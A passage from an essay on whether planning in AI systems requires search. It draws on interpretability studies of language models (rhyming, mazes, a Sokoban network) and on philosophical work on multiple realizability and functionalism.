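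It is still unknown how much preparation for the rhyme happens mid-line in models that don't use the line break. Running both fill-in tests on the same lines from the same models would answer much of this question. It is also unclear whether Haiku or Llama is more typical of large models, and none of these studies covers the strongest current ones.

### Is one future word a plan?

Even if Haiku selects "rabbit" before it writes the line, none of the studies shows that it internally generates several complete lines and picks the best. We should therefore check whether selecting the rhyme word in advance meets the process definitions compared earlier.

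Haiku's rhyming falls short of explicit deliberation, since nobody has found Haiku simulating the text that would follow from each choice. The only one of Bush and colleagues' three conditions it clearly meets is the last, since "rabbit" influences the rest of the line. But "rabbit" is a single action, not a sequence, and there is no evidence that Haiku evaluates it by predicting its consequences.

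Haiku comes closest to meeting the loosest definition, a causally represented plan. Researchers can read the last word from the model's representations before the model writes it, and changing that representation changes what the model writes. But the definition covers later actions in general, and the Anthropic study shows such a representation only for the last word. Haiku's plan is partial, like that of a traveller who has decided to finish the day in Leeds and picks each train because it goes roughly that way, without having worked out a route.

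Haiku arguably did have alternatives, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and suppressing one led Haiku to use the other. This resembles the competition between routes in the Sokoban network. But it would count as search only if the competition depended on an estimate of how each option would turn out, such as whether a sensible line could end in "habit". The experiments don't show what determines the outcome.

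Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested more directly whether models keep alternatives in view, which they call *branch awareness*. They trained small language models to find a path between two points in a network, given as a list of links. Each problem had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. They then looked at problems the model had solved, and asked how much its activity before the answer revealed about the correct path it *didn't* give. Their measure was the ratio

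I(activity; unused correct path) / I(activity; decoy path),

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A ratio above 1 means that the activity carries more information about the unused solution than about the decoy.

For short paths, the ratio was 7.60 in models trained with standard next-token prediction and 6.29 in models trained to predict several tokens at once. For longer paths, it fell to 1.45 and 1.82, respectively. The models therefore retained information about a solution they didn't use, though much less when the problem was harder. On the short paths, their activity before the answer also contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as we would expect if they worked backwards from the goal.

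These ratios show only that the information is present. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't alter the information about the second path to see whether the model's answer changed. A model that traced every link back from the goal would register both correct paths without comparing them. The results also come from small models trained on one kind of puzzle, so we can't infer from them what Haiku does with "habit".

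### What a good rhyme shows about ability

A good couplet is also weak evidence of the abilities on the capacity list. Gemma-2-2B produced an acceptable rhyme for the carrot line, apparently by improvising, so the task doesn't require much foresight.

When a model rhymes a line it has never seen, it shows that it can reach a new goal, though an easy one. This is little evidence that it can handle subgoals that depend on one another, because it can usually write a sensible line first and find a rhyme at the end. We could test replanning by changing the required rhyme when the model is halfway through the line. We could also test whether it recognises an impossible goal by asking for a perfect rhyme for "orange" and seeing whether it says that there isn't one. None of the rhyme studies ran either test. The scores of language models on planning problems, discussed earlier, are far better evidence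 about these abilities.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's ability and also examined its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through square mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze in view. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

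The researchers also tested subgoals. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. This suggests that the model also goes for keys for reasons other than needing them, perhaps because they usually matter in games. Its success with the door therefore may not show that it worked out that it needed the key.

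Probes could recover an imprecise map of the maze from the model's activity, with roughly correct positions for the model and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of those moves must have matched the map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards a goal in open space.

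Another probe was used to predict GPT-OSS-20B's coming moves from its internal activity. The model writes out its reasoning before it moves, which could itself be a form of search if it compares several routes. Before this reasoning, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Afterwards, it predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time but was worse at predicting sequences of five or more. The activity seems to shift from representing a rough route towards representing the immediate step.

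Random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, is too weak a baseline. Routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could read only the first direction and repeated it would do much better.

As in the rhyme studies, the larger gap is between what probes can decode from the model's activity and what the model uses. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of that activity with activity from mazes where the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing it in one layer, at the kinds of tokens where the probes had worked, had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when the activity was replaced in all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or just before the model gives its move. The decoded route may guide the model, but these experiments don't establish whether it does.

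## Is there a principled reason to require search?

Several of the systems described so far choose well without doing anything much like textbook search. The Sokoban network extends many routes at once, the circuit proposed for the prefrontal cortex settles on a path, and the system that repairs a single route never compares it with another. Anyone who says that planning requires search has to explain why the method matters. Search may do something important that other processes can't, or it may just be the method that we think people use or that engineers have usually built. Philosophers of mind had a similar argument about pain in the 1960s.

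### Pain in mammals and molluscs

*Identity theorists* held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that many animals seem to feel pain although their brains differ greatly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* quotes him pointing out that the theory needs a physical state that could occur in the brain of a mammal, a reptile or a mollusc, but never in a creature that can't feel pain. He thought such a state might exist, but called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis".

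The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument as follows:

1. Some mental kinds are *multiply realizable*, which means that different kinds of physical state can carry them out.
2. If different physical kinds can carry out a mental kind, it isn't identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds aren't identical to any one physical kind.

Most philosophers accept the first premise in some form. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) attributes much of this agreement to thought experiments about aliens and artificial minds, but there are also possible examples in nature. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people remember using the hippocampus and bees using their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures.

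The argument from multiple realizability works well for planning. The simulating Sokoban program could run on a laptop or a machine made of gears, or a clerk could work through it on paper, so a criterion that required neurons or silicon would be hard to defend. But all three would carry out the same algorithm, so the example doesn't show whether a system with a different algorithm would plan too. People often explain multiple realizability by comparing the mind to software, and a piece of software remains one particular program whichever machine runs it.

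In 1988 Putnam made the stronger claim that mental states are also "computationally plastic", so two systems can share a mental state without sharing a computational one. If this is true of planning, no single algorithm is necessary for it. But differences between brains don't establish computational plasticity, because different brains could carry out the same computation.

### What functionalism leaves open

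Putnam proposed functionalism as an alternative to the identity theory. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) explains that functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to what a system senses, what it does, and its other mental states. For example, damage to the body tends to cause pain, which tends to cause a desire to end the pain and actions that remove its source. On this view, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whatever the state is made of.

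Block gives two ways in which functionalism differs from behaviourism. Functionalists treat mental states as real causes of behaviour, whereas behaviourists treat them as mere dispositions to behave. Functionalists also define each state partly by its links to other inner states, so on their view two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one had the state in question. Functionalism therefore gives no direct support to a capacity criterion, which does not depend on what happens inside the system.

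A rough functionalist definition of planning might say that a system plans if it has inner states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that

- x₁ varies with the system's goal;
- x₂ varies with what the system has found out about its surroundings and the effects of its actions; and
- x₁ and x₂ together cause x₃, which in turn causes a series of actions that would reach the goal if x₂ is accurate.

The 24-row Sokoban table fails this definition because nothing in it varies with the target or the walls. The simulating program and the Sokoban network both seem to meet it. A stricter definition could also require the system to reach x₃ by generating candidates one at a time, scoring each and keeping the best. The stricter version is just as functionalist, since it also describes only causal roles. Functionalists who agree on everything else could still disagree about which version to use.

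*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) finds the same kind of choice in debates about consciousness. It distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of organisation as critical.

Functionalism probably suits planning better than pain. Critics say a state could play the whole causal role of pain and yet not hurt. It is much harder to imagine a process that plays the whole causal role of planning, down to the right level of detail, and yet isn't planning. The difficulty is saying which level of detail is right.

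### Stable plans and search trees

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes the role of plans in a person's life. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the 9:10 train on Friday. She won't normally reconsider the decision every day, because plans are fairly stable. Her plan requires her to decide how to get to the station, and it rules out incompatible options, such as a dental appointment at 9:30 that day. Bratman thinks we need plans because we have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with other people and with our own later selves.

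This role is coarse because it leaves open how she arrived at her decision. She may have compared six trains or just taken the one a colleague suggested. Tree search is a much finer role. A system that fills it expands one position after another, scores the ends of the branches and takes the best-scoring branch.

A system can fill either role without the other.

| System | Has a stable plan that guides later choices | Does tree search |
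|---|---|---|
| Program that searches once, then makes the moves it found | Yes, though the plan leaves no gaps to fill | Yes |
| Program that searches again before every move and keeps only the first move | No | Yes |
| Sokoban network | Largely | Not in the textbook form |
| 24-row table | No | No |

The second program looks ahead as far as it needs to but commits only to the next move. The Sokoban network comes closer to what Bratman describes. It keeps its routes from one move to the next, delays some pushes until others are done, and lets a strong route suppress competing routes. It also changes a route when a new wall blocks it, which is compatible with stability, since Bratman doesn't think people should stick to plans that no longer work.

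Part of the disagreement about search may arise because "planning" can refer to a state or an activity. If it means having a plan and being guided by it, Bratman's role is a good candidate for a definition, and search is unnecessary. If it means working out what to do, his role isn't enough, because the woman who took her colleague's suggestion has a plan without having worked out which train to take. Search can only be a condition on planning in this second sense.

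### Two ways to plan, or two different things?

Even if we define planning as an activity, it might include both serial and parallel methods. Critics of multiple realizability have thought carefully about when a difference in mechanism amounts to a difference in kind.

In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused defenders of multiple realizability of describing mental states and brains at different *grains*. The defenders describe mental states coarsely, so that people and octopuses share pain, but describe brains so finely that any anatomical difference counts. Bechtel and Mundale argued that mental and physical kinds match once we describe both at the same grain.

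A similar mismatch can occur with planning. Serial and parallel search look like two ways to do one thing if we describe the task only as "finding a route" but describe the methods in detail. If we describe the methods as coarsely as the task, they are also alike, since both lay out possible routes and drop some that fail. The tasks differ too once we describe them in as much detail as the methods. With three options at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten moves. A program that tries them one at a time may have to go through them all, while a network that extends every open route by one square per round needs only about ten rounds.

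The network gains this speed by tracking routes for individual boxes rather than whole board positions, so it may overlook a conflict between two boxes. Tracking whole positions in the same way would require a unit for each of the 38 million positions possible with four boxes in the empty 8-by-8 room. The serial program accounts for conflicts between boxes but is more likely to run out of time.

Lawrence Shapiro (2000) turned the question into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with his example of corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one count as a single realization, because the metals make no difference to how they remove a cork. If two mechanisms do differ in ways that matter, Shapiro thinks we should expect them to share little beyond "numbingly dull" truths, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, which leaves little reason to group them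 together.

Serial and parallel planners seem to share more than the obvious ability to reach goals. Both can adapt to a changed route without new training, both tend to need more time for longer plans, and both go wrong if their information about the world is wrong. These generalizations aren't exactly laws, but they are useful and don't follow from the meaning of the word "planner".

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a related worry of Jaegwon Kim's. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a discovery about one piece of jade needn't hold for another. Planning could similarly cover different kinds of process. Block replied that a category can support some generalisations and not others, which seems right for planning. If one planner adapts to a changed route, that is some reason to expect another to do the same, but how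 the first planner's thinking time grows with the number of options may be specific to its method.

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later proposed a recipe for identifying genuine cases of multiple realization. Two systems must be "differently the same": they must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to that function. Serial and parallel search arguably meet both conditions. A serial program uses a list of untried options to abandon a dead end and try something else, while the Sokoban network does this through negative activity that runs back along the failed route. These different parts contribute to the same function, so the two kinds of search look like two ways to plan.

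The recipe is less helpful if people disagree about what the function is. Polger and Shapiro say that identical behaviour doesn't establish a shared psychological function, which would stop us from counting a table of stored answers as another way to plan. But they rely on scientists' classifications to identify functions, and some of their critics point out that scientists often disagree about how to classify things. For example, an engineer may classify planners by whether their plans work, while a psychologist may classify them by how they produce those plans.

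It is also unclear how similar two performances must be to count as the same function. Researchers rerouted the visual input of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could still see, but worse than other ferrets, so sceptics deny that the rerouted brains perform the same function. By that standard, the chess network trained on Stockfish wouldn't perform the same function as Stockfish, since it plays worse.

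Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a system has to do limits what it can be made of. Many kinds of physical system can perform a simple, single-purpose function, but the brain's functions are so entangled that few other systems could perform them all. If something similar holds for algorithms, a demanding capacity criterion might exclude nearly everything that a process criterion excludes. For example, a system would have difficulty meeting a criterion that required solving any large Sokoban level if it relied on stored answers. Cao notes that a functionalist, a behaviourist and an identity theorist might all agree about which actual systems have minds, for different reasons. Defenders of the two criteria for planning could likewise agree about which actual systems plan, and the choice between the criteria would then matter mainly for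 imaginary systems.

Cao also warns against arguing, as people sometimes do, that problem solving must be multiply realizable because a machine can either speak an answer or show it on a screen. That fact concerns only outputs. A chess program can announce its move in many ways, but we can't infer from this how many processes could have chosen it.

### The case that the requirement is parochial

Block asks us to imagine meeting Martians who behave just as we do. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if the two species had been designed by different engineers. One engineer might have a machine draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might have the machine translate them first into a logical notation that makes the inferences simpler. Block says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't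 intelligent. If some Martians weighed all their routes in parallel, it would seem equally chauvinist to say that they never plan.

Block's example carries more weight because he thinks that processing matters. He denies that his machine with stored conversations is intelligent, whereas Michael Dummett, whom he quotes, was willing to credit a Martian or a robot with knowledge of a language however its internal mechanisms worked.

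Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar bias in research on language models, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. It is the tendency to assume that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general. For example, they think a network that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use would be competent at addition, whereas a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't, because it couldn't handle new sums.

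Someone who requires search needn't make this mistake, because they can accept that a system's method is general and still say that "planning" is the wrong word for it. Search also isn't especially human. If Jensen and colleagues are right about the prefrontal cortex, some human planning works by letting rival paths compete all at once. A strict requirement of serial tree search would exclude that kind of planning, so it would be biased towards textbook algorithms rather than people.

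Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes a pattern in arguments about animals and machines. Optimists observe something that looks like a human ability, and sceptics point to a difference from the human case. The optimists reply that the sceptics have defined the ability too narrowly, and it is then unclear what could settle the dispute. One of her examples is Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo found its moves by tree search, which resembles imagining possible futures, but it couldn't have applied its skill to even a slightly different game. People who agreed on these facts still disagreed about whether AlphaGo was creative.

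Boyle suggests treating these as questions about *natural kinds*, categories that a science needs for its predictions and explanations. Different sciences may need different categories. The brown bears of Alaska's ABC islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. Geneticists have reason to count them as polar bears, while ecologists have reason not to, because the animals are adapted to a different way of life. Similarly, "Does it plan?" might have one correct answer in robotics and another in neuroscience.

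Boyle also uses the idea of an *investigative kind*, a group of things that researchers presume belong together because of some underlying mechanism or structure they have yet to find. Millière and Rathkopf apply this idea to human abilities, which they treat as a first guide to what to look for, not as conditions other systems must meet. On this approach, looking for search first makes sense because many familiar planners use it. But if we find that a system reaches its goals some other way, we may need to revise our idea of planning.

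Boyle (2020) added in a talk, *Don't Ask*, that it makes sense for researchers to classify abilities only when doing so serves some further theoretical interest. A good way to find out whether there is such an interest is to stop using the disputed word and see what people still disagree about. When Guez and colleagues published their Sokoban network in 2019, nobody knew whether it represented its future moves, and researchers could have asked that question without using the word "plan". Probes and interventions have since largely answered it. Guez and colleagues also imagined a perfect imitator of a planning algorithm. If we assume that all the facts about its workings are known, the only remaining dispute is whether it would be useful to group it with planners.

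Another objection to requiring search comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about what to do. Thinking can itself be intelligent or stupid. If every intelligent act needed a prior act of intelligent thinking, that thinking would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin to act.

The claim that good choices always come from search leads to the same regress. A chess program has to choose which moves to examine first and when to stop. If it needed a search to make those choices well, it would need another search to direct that one. At some point it must rely on a rule or a trained response that works without search.

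Ryle's argument is therefore effective against the view that search is the mark of intelligence in general, but much less effective against the view that it is the mark of planning. Someone who holds the second view can say that planning begins with steps that nobody planned, just as a cook can follow a recipe without having a recipe for reading.

The best reply to the charge of parochialism is to remove anything parochial from the definition of search. As Taufeeque and colleagues define it, search doesn't depend on neurons or being human, and Martians could do it in parallel. A critic then has to show that even this weak condition excludes something we have good reason to call planning. The person who fixes a tight connection in their only itinerary still seems to be an example.

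### The case that it is principled

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI researchers are wrong to follow Alan Turing in judging machines by their answers alone. Different mechanisms can produce the same answer, and a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell which one produced it. One system might break a problem into parts, while another might match it to a similar problem seen in training. Both can answer correctly, but only the first is likely to solve a problem that is really different.

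Konigsberg's clearest example comes from school mathematics. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, and in some conditions the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models of its time fell by more than 20 percentage points. An irrelevant sentence shouldn't confuse a person who understands arithmetic, so Konigsberg takes the drop as evidence that the models had relied on resemblance to problems they had seen.

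Konigsberg compares the present situation with psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists treated inner processes as outside the scope of science. Their successors found ways to infer these processes. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning the object in their minds. Shepard and Metzler could not have found this pattern by recording only whether the answers were right or wrong.

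Konigsberg thinks written reasoning doesn't solve the problem because it is just more output. Researchers have found that cutting short or corrupting a language model's written reasoning often has little effect on its answer. So if a model compares three routes in writing and then picks one, we can't assume that the comparison determined its choice. To find out, we would have to change what it wrote about one route and see whether it chose differently.

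This is a good case for investigating how systems choose, but Konigsberg's evidence supports a capacity criterion more than the argument suggests. The researchers who added irrelevant sentences looked only at inputs and outputs, and so did Shepard and Metzler. If a system has produced outputs o₁ to oₙ on n tests, its mechanism must belong to all of the sets M(o₁) to M(oₙ), and well-chosen tests can make the intersection of those sets small. Someone with a capacity criterion can add irrelevant sentences, disguised names and moved walls to the test. Konigsberg recommends such tests, and wants to supplement behavioural evidence rather than replace it.

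If two mechanisms differ in how well they generalise, some test could in principle reveal the difference, so an argument from generalisation gives us no reason to distinguish between mechanisms that no possible test could tell apart. The best reply on behalf of a capacity criterion is therefore that a system's process is excellent evidence of what it will be able to do, but that this doesn't make the process part of what planning is.

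Defenders of a process criterion have two answers. The practical one is that nobody can run every test, and the situations we care about most may be ones we can't stage in advance. Konigsberg accepts that an engineer may not need to know how a system works if it will only face conditions like those of the test, but thinks this changes once the system has to deal with unforeseen conditions. This is a strong reason to examine how a system works, but it still treats process as evidence.

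The better answer is that scientists often define a kind by whatever explains its familiar properties. Boyle mentions gold, whose atomic number of 79 helps to explain its surface properties, and chickenpox, where infection with a particular virus explains why the rash, temperature and aches occur together. People could recognise both long before they knew the explanation. If the abilities to reach new goals, change course and order subgoals usually occur together, and one inner process explains why, there is a good case for defining planning as that process. A system that had these abilities through a different process would then only appear to plan, just as another metal can look like gold.

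This answer depends on the group of abilities having a single explanation. If several unrelated processes produce them, planning is more like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. Even if there is a single explanation, it may be broader than search.

### A test for the requirement

A condition on process should earn its place by telling us something that we couldn't have predicted as well without it. We can check this as follows:

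1. Find systems that do equally well on some set of tasks, although only some of them meet the condition.
2. Change the tasks in a new way, and see whether the condition predicts which systems still succeed.
3. Repeat this with systems of different designs, in case the prediction holds only for the design that suggested the condition.
4. Check whether a weaker condition would have predicted the same results.

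A principled condition should pass all four steps. A parochial condition tends to fail the second or third, and one that is merely too strong fails the fourth.

The door game illustrates this. As before, door A leads through the red room to chest X (10 coins), and door B leads through the blue room to chest Y (2 coins). Four players have all learned to choose A. The first simulates routes one at a time, and the second follows both routes at once. The third keeps a single route and looks for another only if it predicts that this route will not yield the expected coins. The fourth has only a stored value for each door.

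The players then learn about a change by starting in the coloured rooms, without going through the doors. The table shows which door each player should choose next.

| Change | One route at a time | Both routes at once | Repairs a single route | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red room now leads to Y and the blue room to X | B | B | B | A |
| Chest Y now holds 12 coins | B | B | A | A |

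B is the better choice in both cases. The first two players always agree, so requiring search to be serial doesn't help predict anything here, and the requirement fails the second step. It might help predict how long a player takes to choose, but that is a reason to distinguish two kinds of planner rather than to deny that one of them plans.

In the first row, only the player with stored values goes wrong. The other three use what they know about the consequences of their actions when they choose. Using this knowledge is a weaker condition than search, because the third player does it without comparing rival plans. It is also all we need to predict who adapts when an old route stops working, so requiring search fails the fourth step for this kind of change.

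Search does make a difference in the second row. The third player's route still delivers 10 coins, so the player finds no fault with it and never discovers that B now leads to 12. To choose the better of two workable plans, a player has to compare them somehow. This is a principled reason to require search if planning means looking for the best plan. But people often stop at the first plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, and it would be odd to say that they hadn't planned.

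These players are idealised, and real systems may fall between them. In the few examples that Bush and colleagues tried, the Sokoban network changed its plan more reliably when a new wall blocked its route than when a shorter route opened up. We would expect this of a system better at repairing plans than at comparing them.
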